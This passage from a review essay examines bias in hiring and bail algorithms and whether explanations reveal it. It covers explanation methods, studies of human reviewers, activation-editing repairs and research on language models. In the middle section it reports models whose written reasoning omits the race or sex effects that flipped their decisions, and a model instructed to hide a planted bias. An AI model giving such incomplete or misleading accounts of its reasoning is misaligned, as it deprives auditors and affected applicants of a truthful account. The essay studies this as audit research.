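Ignoring a protected attribute can hurt a group when the same fact means different things in different groups, as with employment gaps among men and women. Deck and colleagues give the example of college admission tests, which richer applicants can afford to train for and retake. An explanation showing that a model gave no weight to group membership would look reassuring even if the model underestimated applicants from the poorer group.

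Deck and colleagues point out that measuring formal unfairness doesn't require an explanation. The invented company could find its 1.8-point gap from applicants' scores and groups alone. But it couldn't tell from those figures that the gap comes from the postcode, so explanations seem more useful for finding the cause of a gap than for finding the gap.

### Finding the cause of a known gap

An analyst can apply an explanation method to the gap between groups instead of to one person's score. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, describe a way to do this. The analyst shuffles one input at random among the applicants, runs the model again and measures the gap again:

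contribution of an input = original gap − average gap after shuffling that input

If the company shuffles experience, the gap stays at about 1.8 points, so experience contributes nothing to it. If it shuffles the postcode, members of both groups are equally likely to have P on their files and the gap disappears, so the postcode contributes all of it. Shuffling correctly identifies the cause, even though race was never an input.

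Arnold, Dobbie and Hull did something similar with real bail records from New York. They traced a model's racial gap to its inputs and then removed the gap. Their model was simple, so they could read its weights instead of having to estimate them.

Deck and colleagues cite other methods that attribute unfairness to particular inputs or training records. They also accept that explanations can help people consider whether a model relies on inputs it ought to use, for example when it classifies images.

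These methods have limits even when they work as intended. They require a record of each person's group. If the model also used another proxy, such as the applicant's school, shuffling the postcode alone would leave part of the gap. The company also would not learn whether the postcode penalty was justified.

Explaining how a model uses its inputs may also fail to reveal a bad label. Even a perfect account of how the health-care algorithm used its inputs would not have shown that cost was a poor measure of illness. Deck and colleagues quote an evaluation by Alikhademi and colleagues, who concluded that LIME can't detect problems such as biased data.

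### Do people notice unfairness when they see an explanation?

Readers can overlook evidence of unfairness in an explanation, or notice it and not consider it unfair. Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, tested this with 160 American online workers and a model that predicted reoffending from the Broward County data. Unlike COMPAS, this model used race as an input. Half the participants saw predictions from a version trained on the original data, and half from a version trained on data that the researchers had adjusted to reduce racial bias. The adjustment changed the weight on race from 0.177 to −0.036.

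Each participant judged six people, two of whom would have received the opposite prediction if their race had been different. They also saw one of four kinds of explanation:

- the weight of every input, shown as a row of plus or minus signs
- the share of past defendants in each category, such as each age band, who had the predicted outcome
- the changes to this person's file that would have reversed the prediction
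- the share of past defendants with identical files who had the predicted outcome

Participants rated the adjusted model's predictions as fairer. They also rated predictions that depended on race as less fair, a difference that was very unlikely to be due to chance. Explanations of the individual case exposed these predictions better than descriptions of the whole model did, and the most effective explanations listed changes that would have reversed the prediction. But this worked only for participants who already thought using race was unfair. The other third, who thought it was fair or had no strong view, did not rate the original model as less fair than the adjusted one.

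Dodge and colleagues made the unfair cases easier to notice than they would be in practice. The prediction depended on race in a third of the cases each participant saw, but the researchers had found only 23 people for whom this was true and 992 for whom it was not. Every participant also saw some explanation, so the experiment can't show how much unfairness people would have noticed without one.

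Noticing unfairness is useful only if it leads to better decisions. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) asked 600 people to decide whether short online biographies belonged to professors or teachers, and paid them a bonus for each correct answer. Everyone saw the same 14 biographies with the same recommendations from a model, eight of which were correct. The six mistakes all followed gender stereotypes, with the model classifying three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

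A third of the participants saw no explanation. Another third saw highlighted words relevant to the job, such as "faculty" or "phd". The rest saw highlighted words associated with gender, such as "husband" or "dance". Both sets of highlights were accurate, because the researchers had trained two models on different words and chosen biographies for which both models gave the same prediction.

| | No explanation | Job-related words | Gendered words |
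|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| Fairness rating, from 1 to 5 | Not asked | 3.53 | 2.54 |
| Gender gap in professors mistaken for teachers | 19.3 points | Larger | 9.7 points |

The explanations made no clear difference to accuracy. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have been right 57% of the time, about as often as the participants were. Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?* reports that people who saw gendered words rejected recommendations at a rate 4.5 percentage points higher than those who saw job-related words, but were no better at choosing which ones to reject.

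The gender gap narrowed because participants made different mistakes. Those who saw gendered words mistook fewer female professors, and somewhat more male professors, for teachers. Suppose a participant suspects sexism and changes her answers for two women from "teacher" to "professor", one correctly and one wrongly. Her accuracy stays the same, but she mistakes one fewer female professor for a teacher.

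The job-related highlights instead made people think the model was fairer and reject fewer of its recommendations. The gender gap grew, although the recommendations were exactly as stereotyped as before. An employer that showed recruiters only such explanations could make a biased model more influential without saying anything false about it. The effects may differ in size in real hiring, because the participants were members of the public and the researchers had chosen biographies on which the model's mistakes always followed stereotypes.

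Daish and colleagues report a more favourable result. They asked 48 Americans to make parole decisions without help, with an AI recommendation, or with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's racial bias. For each participant, they measured the difference in accuracy between decisions about Black and white candidates. This difference averaged 26.6 percentage points without help, 16.7 with a recommendation and 11.1 with both. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60%.

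Chance could explain that whole decline. Participants made 8 decisions without help, 16 with a recommendation and 32 with the chart. Someone with no racial bias who judges four candidates of each race might get three right in one group and two in the other, a gap of 25 points. Such gaps tend to shrink as people make more decisions. If people were right 60% of the time about both races, chance alone would produce average gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points in the three conditions, respectively. Daish and colleagues say that a simulation before the experiment found no significant effect from the different numbers of decisions, but that result is hard to reconcile with these figures.

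The charts also didn't describe a real model. The researchers generated them with random numbers and balanced the recommendations so that they favoured neither race. Because there was no bias to find, the experiment can't show whether explanations help people find it. Participants also rated the version with charts as harder to use.

Some people may not read explanations closely. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that participants did not read every explanation in detail, contrary to what the study had assumed. A recruiter with a minute for each file has even less time to do so.

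Research on whether explanations improve accuracy in general is also mixed. Schoeffer and colleagues cite an experiment by Lai and Tan in which explanations greatly improved people's ability to detect deception, but also a review that found no significant benefit in most experiments. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) describes some cases in which people with explanations did better than either people or the AI alone, and many others in which explanations made people worse at telling when to follow the AI's advice.

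### Less accurate explanations for some groups

An explanation method can be accurate on average but much less accurate for one group. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured this on four datasets on income, law students, intensive-care patients and rearrests. They trained a neural network and a simpler logistic regression on each dataset, then explained both models with four methods. They measured fidelity, which is how closely an explanation reproduces the model's decisions, whether or not those decisions are right.

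The largest gaps between groups occurred when LIME explained neural networks. On the income records, its explanations matched the network's decisions about 21 percentage points more often for one sex than for the other. On the law-school records, they matched 21 points less often for the worst-served racial group than on average. On the rearrest records, the gap between the two racial groups was only 2.4 points for the network and 0.3 for the logistic regression. On average, the explanations matched the models' decisions more than 85% of the time in every case, so an auditor who checked only the average would have missed the large gaps.

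For explanations based on Shapley values, the gap was zero when they included all the model's inputs. The gap appeared when the researchers included only some of the inputs, as companies often do to keep explanations short. Retraining LIME to focus on the files it had got wrong narrowed the neural network's gaps on three of the four sets of records, but not on the rearrest records.

Such errors can hide discrimination or make a fair model look discriminatory. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that, if an auditor judges a model by a simpler imitation of it,

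gap in the imitation's decisions − gap in the model's decisions = average error for one group − average error for the other

Suppose a hiring model passes 60% of men and 50% of women, while the imitation passes 60% of men and 58% of women. The imitation's average error is zero for men and 8 points for women. An auditor who relies on the imitation sees a gap of 2 points when the true gap is 10.

Balagopalan and colleagues estimated how unequal fidelity could harm decisions by simulating a law-school admissions officer who relied on a model and its explanations. They calculated that it could lead to more than 200 wrong decisions among 60,000 applicants. This figure is a rough illustration because it assumes that explanations would influence the officer as much as they influenced people doing a different task.

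Popoola and Sheppard, who surveyed more than 300 publications, suggest one reason why fidelity differs between groups. If a model was trained on data from few people in a minority group, or treats them in a more complicated way, a simple formula is less likely to fit its behaviour towards them. They describe explanations as systematically worse for minorities, but Balagopalan and colleagues found that the smallest group did not always have the worst explanations. An employer would therefore need to measure fidelity separately for every group.

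Popoola and Sheppard also argue that people can make explanations misrepresent a model, so no method that uses only inputs and outputs can certify that a model reasons fairly. An explanation that shows no unfair treatment is therefore weak evidence that a model is fair. An explanation that suggests unfair treatment can still be useful, because an auditor can test it. If it indicates that a postcode lowers applicants' scores by 3 points, the auditor can change the postcode on real files and see whether the scores change.

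Even a faithful explanation may help some groups more than others. A person who has a lawyer or reads the language well can more easily understand an explanation and challenge the decision. Popoola and Sheppard know of no metric for whether different groups can understand and act on the explanations they receive equally well. They say that finding out would require tests with the recipients.

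## Do language models state the biases that move their decisions?

A language model can generate an explanation of its own score, without LIME or Shapley values. If an employer asks for reasons, the model writes a chain of thought, which is reasoning in ordinary words before the answer. An auditor can read it like a recruiter's notes, without knowing anything about the model's weights. If the reasoning always included whatever changed the decision, discrimination would be easy to see even in a very large model.

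But these reasons might be as unreliable as the ones shoppers gave for choosing between identical stockings. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* describes models that sometimes answered yes to both "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", with a plausible-looking argument each time. Someone who saw only one of the arguments might have had no reason to doubt it.

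*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes incomplete explanations, which omit a factor that influenced the answer, from unsound ones, which cite a factor that didn't. Incomplete explanations are the bigger worry in discrimination cases. A model might explain its rejection of the warehouse applicant by citing her real lack of recent experience, but omit that it would have passed a man with the same gap.

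### How to search for unstated influences

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for such omissions. They call a factor an "unverbalized bias" if it meets two conditions:

1. Changing the factor flips decisions in one direction more often than in the other, by more than chance would explain. They test this with McNemar's statistic.
2. The model cites the factor as a reason in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

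Repeating a fact from the file doesn't count as citing it. Writing that a fact is irrelevant does count.

The search first sorts the files for a task into ten groups of similar files and takes three from each. A language model reads these 30 files, without seeing any decisions, and proposes factors that might sway a biased reader, such as the applicant's sex or how formally the applicant writes. A second model then writes two versions of each file, one with the factor and one without.

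A third model checks whether the two versions differ in anything else that could affect the decision. This check removed 42% of the proposed factors. For example, one test of school prestige replaced elite universities with community colleges, but often also changed a bachelor's degree to a lower one.

Next, the program drops any factor that the model already cites in more than 30% of its ordinary responses. It tests the remaining factors on larger and larger batches of files. To limit false alarms, the researchers divided the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of factors tested. With 50 factors, the threshold for each would be 0.1%.

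The researchers tested the search by instructing a model to favour certain loan applicants and hide the bias. The search found 34 of the 40 planted biases. When they instructed the model to state its bias openly, the search correctly excluded all 40.

### What seven models left out

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models from 2025 on 1,336 résumés for a software job, 2,500 invented loan applications and 1,500 invented university applications. The table gives the number of models with each unstated preference:

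| Unstated preference for … | Hiring | Loans | Admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Black or other minority applicants | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Minority religions | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fluent Spanish | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct English | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal writing | 0 | 2 | 0 |

A factor can score zero even if it affected decisions, because the models may have cited it. In one hiring test, correct English raised the acceptance rate by 21.5 percentage points, and the model cited it in 79% of responses.

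The unstated preferences were much smaller, between 1.5 and 6 points. When the researchers calculated margins of error by a second method, 35 of the 52 effects were clearly different from zero, so some of the smaller ones are uncertain. None of the effects favoured men or white applicants.

In one of the loan tests, the two versions of an application differed only in one sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where the decision differed between versions. In one such pair, the applicant's finances were identical, but the model's reasoning described his debts as too heavy for his income in one version and as outweighed by his creditworthiness in the other.

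Another application was from a janitor who reported an income of $156,564. The model rejected him, citing possible fraud, when the file described him as Caucasian, but approved the loan, citing his strong income, when it described him as African American. A loan officer who read only the rejection would probably have found the suspicion reasonable. This one flip could be chance, but across 1,490 applications the model favored minority applicants by 6 points. It cited ethnicity in 1.7% of the cases where its decision flipped.

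Models cited most of the factors the search considered. Excluding Grok 4.1 Fast, the search covered 1,926 combinations of a factor and a model. It dropped 1,554 (81%) because the model cited the factor too often, found no clear effect in 323, and reported 49 unstated biases.

The 81% overstates how often models disclose an influence, because the search dropped many cited factors without first testing whether they had any effect. The loan decisions of one model, QwQ-32B, provide a more useful figure. Of 99 factors that clearly affected its decisions, it cited 96 often enough for the search to drop them. The other three were one test of gender and two of ethnicity.

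The same pattern holds across the six models, where 43 of the 49 unstated biases concerned sex, race, ethnicity or religion, though several of these came from different tests of the same attribute. An auditor who relied on the models' written reasons would therefore learn much more about how they treated credit scores and experience than about the attributes that matter in a discrimination claim.

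### Influence and unfairness

Arcuschin and colleagues call a factor a bias if it systematically shifts decisions, whether or not the shift is unfair. They describe their findings as candidates for an audit. For example, a preference for Spanish speakers could be sensible in a job with Spanish-speaking customers, but the job description they used didn't mention languages.

To test whether language skills in general raised acceptance, the researchers added fluent French, German or Mandarin to the résumés instead. In a first round of tests on four models, Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5 points, while French and German made little difference. Mandarin had a clear effect on only one model. This suggests that Spanish acted partly as a proxy for ethnicity, but the estimates are rough because each test used only 200 pairs.

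Mentioning an attribute doesn't prevent it from affecting the decision. Grok 4.1 Fast wrote about race far more often than the other models. In one admissions test, it did so in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. It often counted minority status in an applicant's favour without being asked to consider diversity. On loan applications, it sometimes wrote that such details were irrelevant. The search treats such a disclaimer as a citation, so it could miss a model that called race irrelevant but gave weight to it anyway.

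### Realistic prompts and neutral reasons

The résumés in the hiring test came from an earlier study, *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025). Karvonen and Marks asked models to screen candidates, changed the names to signal a different race or sex, and compared the interview rates. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate.

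With a simple prompt, four open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) had racial gaps of less than 2 percentage points. The researchers then added a real company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for one of the models, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 points to 11. Across all the tests, gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black candidates over white candidates and women over men.

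Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they were given Meta's details and answered only yes or no. Asking for reasoning first removed these gaps, but they returned when the models were also told to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Deleting phrases in Meta's description that welcomed people from all backgrounds made little difference, so those phrases probably don't explain the direction of the gap.

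An employer that had tested its model only with the simple prompt would have found almost nothing wrong. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) similarly argues that, in audits generally, the choice of test can affect the result about as much as the applicant's group does.

Karvonen and Marks then looked for signs of these gaps in the models' reasoning. Neither a keyword search nor a reading by GPT-4o found race or gender mentioned as a reason. They looked more closely at a version of Claude 4 Sonnet trained to reason at length, which chose Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Changing the name reversed its decision on 63 résumés, but its reasoning in those cases gave neutral-sounding justifications and never acknowledged race or gender. Anyone checking for discrimination by reading these explanations would have missed it, but the paired test detected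 it without using them.

Hiding names would not have solved the problem. The researchers removed names from the résumés and listed membership of an alumni network for either a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mostly white one, such as Georgetown. The open-weight models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. This test is less clean than changing a name, because the colleges may differ in other ways that an employer would care about.

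In comments on *Race and Gender Bias as an Example of Unfaithful Chain of Thought*, the researchers' summary of the work on the forum LessWrong, readers objected that the "realistic" prompts described the company at length but included almost nothing about the job. The researchers conceded this. Readers also argued that AI companies may have little incentive to remove a bias in this direction. If so, the result is weaker evidence about whether models conceal behaviour that their developers have tried hard to train out.

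### Does an omission make the reasons false?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to calling reasoning unfaithful just because it leaves something out. A model's calculation involves far more than a few paragraphs can hold, so any account of it in words must leave things out. In their experiments with planted hints, models allowed to reason at greater length mentioned the hint much more often, in up to 90% of cases in some settings.

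This is a fair objection to the claim that the stated reasons played no part in the decision. It helps the warehouse applicant less, because she needs to know whether her sex made a difference and may receive only one short explanation. Models may also mention planted hints more readily than race or sex. Earlier work had found that reasoning models mention planted hints far more often than conventional models do. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, which has extra training in reasoning, with a conventionally trained model built on the same base, and found three unstated biases in each on the loan applications.

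Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, give a more favourable assessment. Their test resembles Zerilli's proposal that a good explanation should help people predict later decisions. A second model sees one decision and predicts what the first model will decide about a similar file, once without the first model's explanation and once with it. The score is

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

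An explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 79% removes 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations raised accuracy more than explanations written by other models, which suggests that they contain some information about how the model decides that the other models' explanations lack.

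Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of explanations misled every predictor. In one moral dilemma, a car had to continue into four men or swerve into four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men. In an income-prediction task, however, changing a person's sex, race or age was no more likely than usual to expose a misleading explanation.

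These results are consistent with the findings on hiring. An explanation that correctly names education and occupation helps predict most decisions, even if it omits an attribute that changes three decisions in a hundred. So if explanations help predict a model's decisions on average, that is only weak evidence that the model treats groups equally.

### Which groups do the biases favour, and why?

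The preference for women and Black candidates matches most results of Gao and colleagues' audit of 14 models. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that developers may have overcorrected when training models not to disadvantage these groups, but they have no direct evidence for this.

In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested 29 models on invented candidates for 177 occupations, explicitly stating each candidate's sex, race and any disability. Models that had completed the final stage of training, which teaches them to follow instructions and human preferences, were 13% more likely to select women than otherwise identical men. They were also 8% more likely to select Black candidates than white ones, and 6% less likely to select disabled candidates than candidates without a disability.

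The researchers then compared ten models before and after this final stage of training. It made the advantages for women and Black candidates about five times as large and more than doubled the penalty for disability. An employer couldn't solve the problem by using the earlier versions, because their decisions hardly depended on candidates' qualifications.

The training data for the Olmo 3 family of models is public, so Wang, Shen and Thaler could search it for an explanation of the disability penalty. In the safety portion of the data, examples advocating equal standing for disabled people were 34% rarer than similar examples about gender and 40% rarer than those about race. This fits the results but doesn't prove that the shortage caused the penalty. Outsiders couldn't have made this comparison for a commercial model with secret training data.

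The direction of the bias can also change with the wording of a job advertisement. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, had six small models rate how well jobs suited candidates with identical qualifications. The models gave women lower ratings when advertisements used words such as "competitive" and "decisive", and gave candidates who weren't white lower ratings when advertisements used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit". *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) notes that most research finds a preference for women, but suggests that the direction may depend on the task and the language of the job description. An employer would therefore need to run paired tests with its own advertisements.

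### Editing the model's internal representations

Karvonen and Marks found that instructing the models not to discriminate failed under realistic conditions, so they tried to change how the models represent race and sex. A language model represents each word with numbers called activations. If some combination of these numbers tracks the applicant's race, setting that combination to the same value for everyone should stop it from affecting the decision.

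They found the combination for race in three steps, and repeated the process for sex:

1. They ran the model on invented files about Black and white people and averaged the activations for each group.
2. They subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction that separates the two groups. They adjusted it for how much each number normally varies and scaled it to length 1, giving *u*.
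3. They measured how far each group's average lies along *u* and took the midpoint, *b*.

When the model reads a real résumé, the edit replaces each list of activations *v* with

v′ = v − (⟨v,u⟩ − b)u

Here ⟨v,u⟩ is the distance of *v* along the direction *u*. Suppose a model has only two activations and the first one tracks race, so u = (1,0). The first activation averages 4 for white applicants and −2 for Black applicants, so the midpoint *b* is 1. For a white applicant with v = (4,5), the distance along *u* is 4, which is 3 more than the midpoint, so the edit subtracts 3 from the first number and gives (1,5). A Black applicant with the same résumé might start at (−2,5) and also end at (1,5). The second number, which might represent experience, stays the same.

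The real edit changes thousands of numbers, at every word and every layer. It kept the gaps in interview rates typically below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5, even with the company details in the prompt. It also greatly reduced the preference for graduates of historically Black colleges, although the researchers had found the direction for race using files that didn't contain that clue.

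To measure the cost in ability, Karvonen and Marks gave the models MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, before and after the edit:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% |

The loss was negligible for two models and fairly large for the smallest. A cruder edit that set the distance along *u* to zero instead of to the midpoint damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers. Where the models had shown no bias, the midpoint edit changed the overall acceptance rate by at most 1.8 points.

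Other attempts to edit models internally have had more modest results. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, reduced a small model's racial bias in university admissions by 37% to 57%, but found that changing the prompt's format could alter how the model represented race. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) used a related method to reduce bias towards standard English. The method outperformed the alternatives on all six models tested, but one measure of bias fell by only 7% to 21%.

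The midpoint edit applies the same formula to every applicant, so an employer can use it without knowing anyone's race, whereas Arnold, Dobbie and Hull's corrected bail model had to use each defendant's race. But the edit covers only the attributes someone has chosen to look for. Karvonen and Marks handled two races and two sexes, and their edit wasn't designed to remove a penalty for disability. They also hadn't compared it with retraining the model on suitable examples, which they agreed would be a useful test.

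Karvonen and Marks could edit the activations of only the four open-weight models. An employer that uses GPT-4o or Claude can't access the activations, so it would have to persuade the developer to make the edit. It would also need paired tests to confirm that the edit worked, because the models gave neutral-sounding reasons even when the gap was 11 points.

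## Does a bias get corrected once it is found?

An employer that finds a gap with a paired test can try to change how its recruiters decide, repair its model, or have a person check the model's advice. Each can leave the gap in place, and some attempts have widened or reversed it.

### Correcting people

Axt and To (2024) report in *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* that many programmes for reducing discrimination have only weak or limited evidence behind them. It has often been difficult to make programmes work in new settings, reach many people or produce lasting change. Axt and To think changing what people do is more promising than changing how they feel. In one mock trial, jurors heard unflattering evidence about a defendant and were told to ignore it. They still thought him more aggressive, but were no more likely to convict him.

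Training seems to help most when people quickly find out whether they were right. Weather forecasters get this feedback every day, and their forecasts of rain are very accurate. In an experiment on favouritism towards attractive people, practice with feedback reduced the bias, while financial incentives had no effect. A game that showed players their own confirmation bias produced long-term changes in related errors of judgement, but those errors did not involve discrimination. Recruiters rarely find out whether they were right to reject someone, so it would be hard to train them this way on real decisions.

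Setting the criteria in advance has a better record. Axt and To cite a hiring experiment in which committing to criteria beforehand eliminated gender bias. Without that commitment, a recruiter can decide that experience matters most when the man has more experience, and that education matters most when he has more education. Structured interviews apply the same idea by asking every applicant the same questions and scoring the answers on a set scale. But an interviewer can still score an answer lower because of the applicant's accent, and criteria applied to everyone can still be unfair, as Duke Power's diploma rule was.

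Employers can also hide applicants' names, which is a form of blinding (Hertwig, 2023, *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases*). Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment showed that names alone changed who got a call, so hiding them would remove that cause. Other clues to race often remain, such as membership of a Black student union. Hiding an applicant's sex can also remove useful context, since an employment gap may mean something different for a woman than for a man.

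All these methods rely on recruiters wanting to be fair. Axt and To limit their review to unintended discrimination and acknowledge that a sizeable minority of people consciously want to express prejudice. A recruiter who wants to do so could commit in advance to criteria that favour the preferred group.

### Repairing a model

The simplest repair is to remove the protected attribute from the inputs, but Cofone argues in *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem* that this rarely protects a group because other inputs act as proxies. The law also requires a company to ignore the attribute to avoid disparate treatment but consider it to avoid disparate impact. Cofone proposes altering the training data. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) goes further and argues that letting the algorithm use race is sometimes the best way to offset biased data.

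Other facts about a defendant can act as proxies for race in a model that never receives it. Using New York bail records, Arnold and colleagues built a conventional model from 12 facts about each defendant's record and current charge, without including race. All 12 differed on average between Black and white defendants who would have behaved the same way if released, and nearly all of these differences raised Black defendants' scores.

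A second repair is to change the training data. The health-care algorithm improved when its makers changed the label from spending to illness, which they had records of. An employer with only promotion records has no better label, but it could give some records more weight in training. In the earlier example, the model learned from managers' decisions that 30% of group A and 20% of group B were promoted, although the groups were equally productive. If each promoted worker in B counted about 1.7 times, the model would learn a rate of 30% for both groups.

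That is the right correction only if the managers were unfair. If 27 of the workers in B had been productive, compared with 40 in A, the same change would make the model overrate B relative to A. The promotion records would be identical in both cases, so the employer needs other evidence of productivity before it can choose the extra weight.

Correcting a label can make a model more accurate without making it much fairer. When Arnold and colleagues corrected only for the unknown behaviour of jailed defendants, their model became more accurate, but the racial gap in its scores barely changed.

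The third kind of repair acts on the gap directly, by constraining the model or adjusting its results. Suppose a bail model uses two inputs, and their averages differ between equally risky Black and white defendants as follows:

| Input | Black average minus white average | Weight | Contribution to the gap in scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past convictions | +0.4 | 3 | +1.2 |
| Past missed hearings | −0.2 | 2 | −0.4 |
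| Total | | | +0.8 |

Arnold and colleagues compare three ways to remove such a gap:

- **Adjust the inputs.** The court subtracts 0.4 from each Black defendant's count of convictions, adds 0.2 to the count of missed hearings, and retrains the model.
- **Constrain the weights.** The program looks for the most accurate weights whose contributions cancel out. Weights of 2 and 4 would work, because 0.4 × 2 equals 0.2 × 4.
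- **Adjust the scores.** The court subtracts 0.8 from every Black defendant's score.

In New York, all three methods removed the gap and were about equally accurate. Adjusting the scores also works for models that don't simply add up their inputs. With constrained weights, if race isn't an input, the court needs to know defendants' race only during training, not when it scores someone new. But the developers have still used race to choose the weights, so a court might object to that too.

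A common shortcut for correcting a biased algorithm removes the whole average difference between racial groups from each input, without comparing people who are equally risky. Arnold and colleagues note that if the groups differ in real risk, this generally fails to remove the gap between equally risky people. Their own method has to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. But when they skipped this estimate and used only released defendants, the remaining gap was small enough to be due to chance.

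They also concede that a model repaired this way will generally still be biased by at least one other definition of fairness, for the reasons raised in the COMPAS dispute, so a court has to choose which inequality to remove.

Separate cut-offs are a cruder version of the same repair. The employer whose model scored group A at 30% and group B at 20% could interview everyone in A above 25% and everyone in B above 15%, so that applicants from both groups would get interviews. But the scores would be just as wrong as before, and a manager who later used them to rank the interviewees would put everyone from A first.

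### Telling a language model to be fair

An employer that rents a language model can't retrain it, so the obvious way to try to correct a bias is to give the model an instruction. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* tested an instruction on five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o. The researchers converted 60 real résumés to the standard Japanese format and paired each with 12 men's and 12 women's names. The models scored candidates from 1 to 10, and women scored 0.16 points higher on average than men with the same résumé.

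The instruction was to disregard the candidate's name and sex completely, not to infer sex from the name, and to judge only skills, experience and achievements. Women's average advantage fell to 0.14 points, a change that could easily be due to chance. In one model, Llama 3.3 70B, the estimated preference for women grew. The experiment tested only one wording, so a different one might work better.

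Replacing the name with a placeholder removed nearly all of the advantage. This was inevitable because the résumés in each pair differed only in the name. In real files, hobbies or languages may still suggest a candidate's background. The placeholder also led GPT-4o to refuse to evaluate 42% of the files that contained it.

Gerszberg and colleagues had similar results with older models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Neither asking the models for reasons nor adding a statement about diversity, equity and inclusion reliably reduced the gender gap. But asking for reasons made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire any given candidate, depending on the names and the rest of the prompt.

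Friendlier job advertisements can make the gap larger. Kitahara and Yamaguchi compared ratings under advertisements that welcomed under-represented candidates with ratings under ones that stressed polish and "cultural fit":

| Average rating, from 1 to 10 | Welcoming wording | "Cultural fit" wording |
|---|---|---|
| White candidates | 7.16 | 6.16 |
| Black candidates | 8.45 | 6.25 |
| Hispanic candidates | 8.38 | 6.41 |
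| Asian candidates | 8.26 | 6.69 |

The welcoming wording raised everyone's ratings, but it raised white candidates' ratings the least. White candidates trailed the other groups by 1.1 to 1.3 points under that wording, compared with 0.1 to 0.5 points under the other wording. An employer that rewrote its advertisements to stop penalising minority candidates would have widened the gap. However, the models rated how well a job suited a candidate, which isn't quite the same as screening applicants.

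Developers can retrain their models, but their first corrections may have gone too far. In Gao and colleagues' audit, OpenAI's models went from favouring white names in 2023 to favouring Black names by 0.6 percentage points in 2024, and had no clear preference by 2026. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers first trained models to favour minority candidates and later brought them closer to neutral. But three models from one company are weak evidence of a trend, and they differ in many ways besides their fairness training.

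### When a person reviews the model's advice

Most employers keep a person in the process. According to a 2024 figure from the company Resume Builder, 21% of companies reject applicants without any human review. Review helps only if the reviewer notices the model's mistakes and knows which ones to correct.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested this by having 528 people screen candidates in 1,526 scenarios covering 16 occupations. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Names and membership of student or heritage groups signalled each candidate's race, and the researchers had checked that the work histories being compared were about equally good. The design gave each participant four scenarios: one without AI, one with a simulated AI that favoured nobody, and two with a simulated AI that favoured either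 the white candidates or the Black, Hispanic or Asian candidates competing with them.

Without AI, or with an AI that favoured no group, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the AI favoured a group, participants did too, up to 90% of the time. Their choices closely followed its recommendations whichever group it favoured and however strong the bias was. Hiring experience made no difference. Some people who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant were still influenced by them.

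The reviewers in this experiment showed no measurable racial bias of their own, but they corrected little of the model's bias. The design gave them little reason to disagree with the AI, because the candidates were equally good and accepting its choice didn't lower the quality of the selection. They also saw only four short lists of candidates, which makes a pattern harder to spot than it would be in a thousand files. Participants might have resisted more if the AI had passed over someone clearly better.

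Some participants first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link race with status. It resembles tests used in workplace bias training. Those who took it were up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who went against racial stereotypes about the job. This would offset the bias of an AI that followed the stereotypes, but would add to the bias of one that already leaned the other way. The experiment doesn't show how long the effect lasts, since participants took the test just before they screened the résumés.

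Judges have followed advice much less uniformly. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) studied Kentucky, where judges already received risk scores. In June 2011 they also began to receive a recommendation not to require money bail from defendants at low or moderate risk. Albright compared the change in those cases with the change in high-risk cases, which carried no such recommendation.

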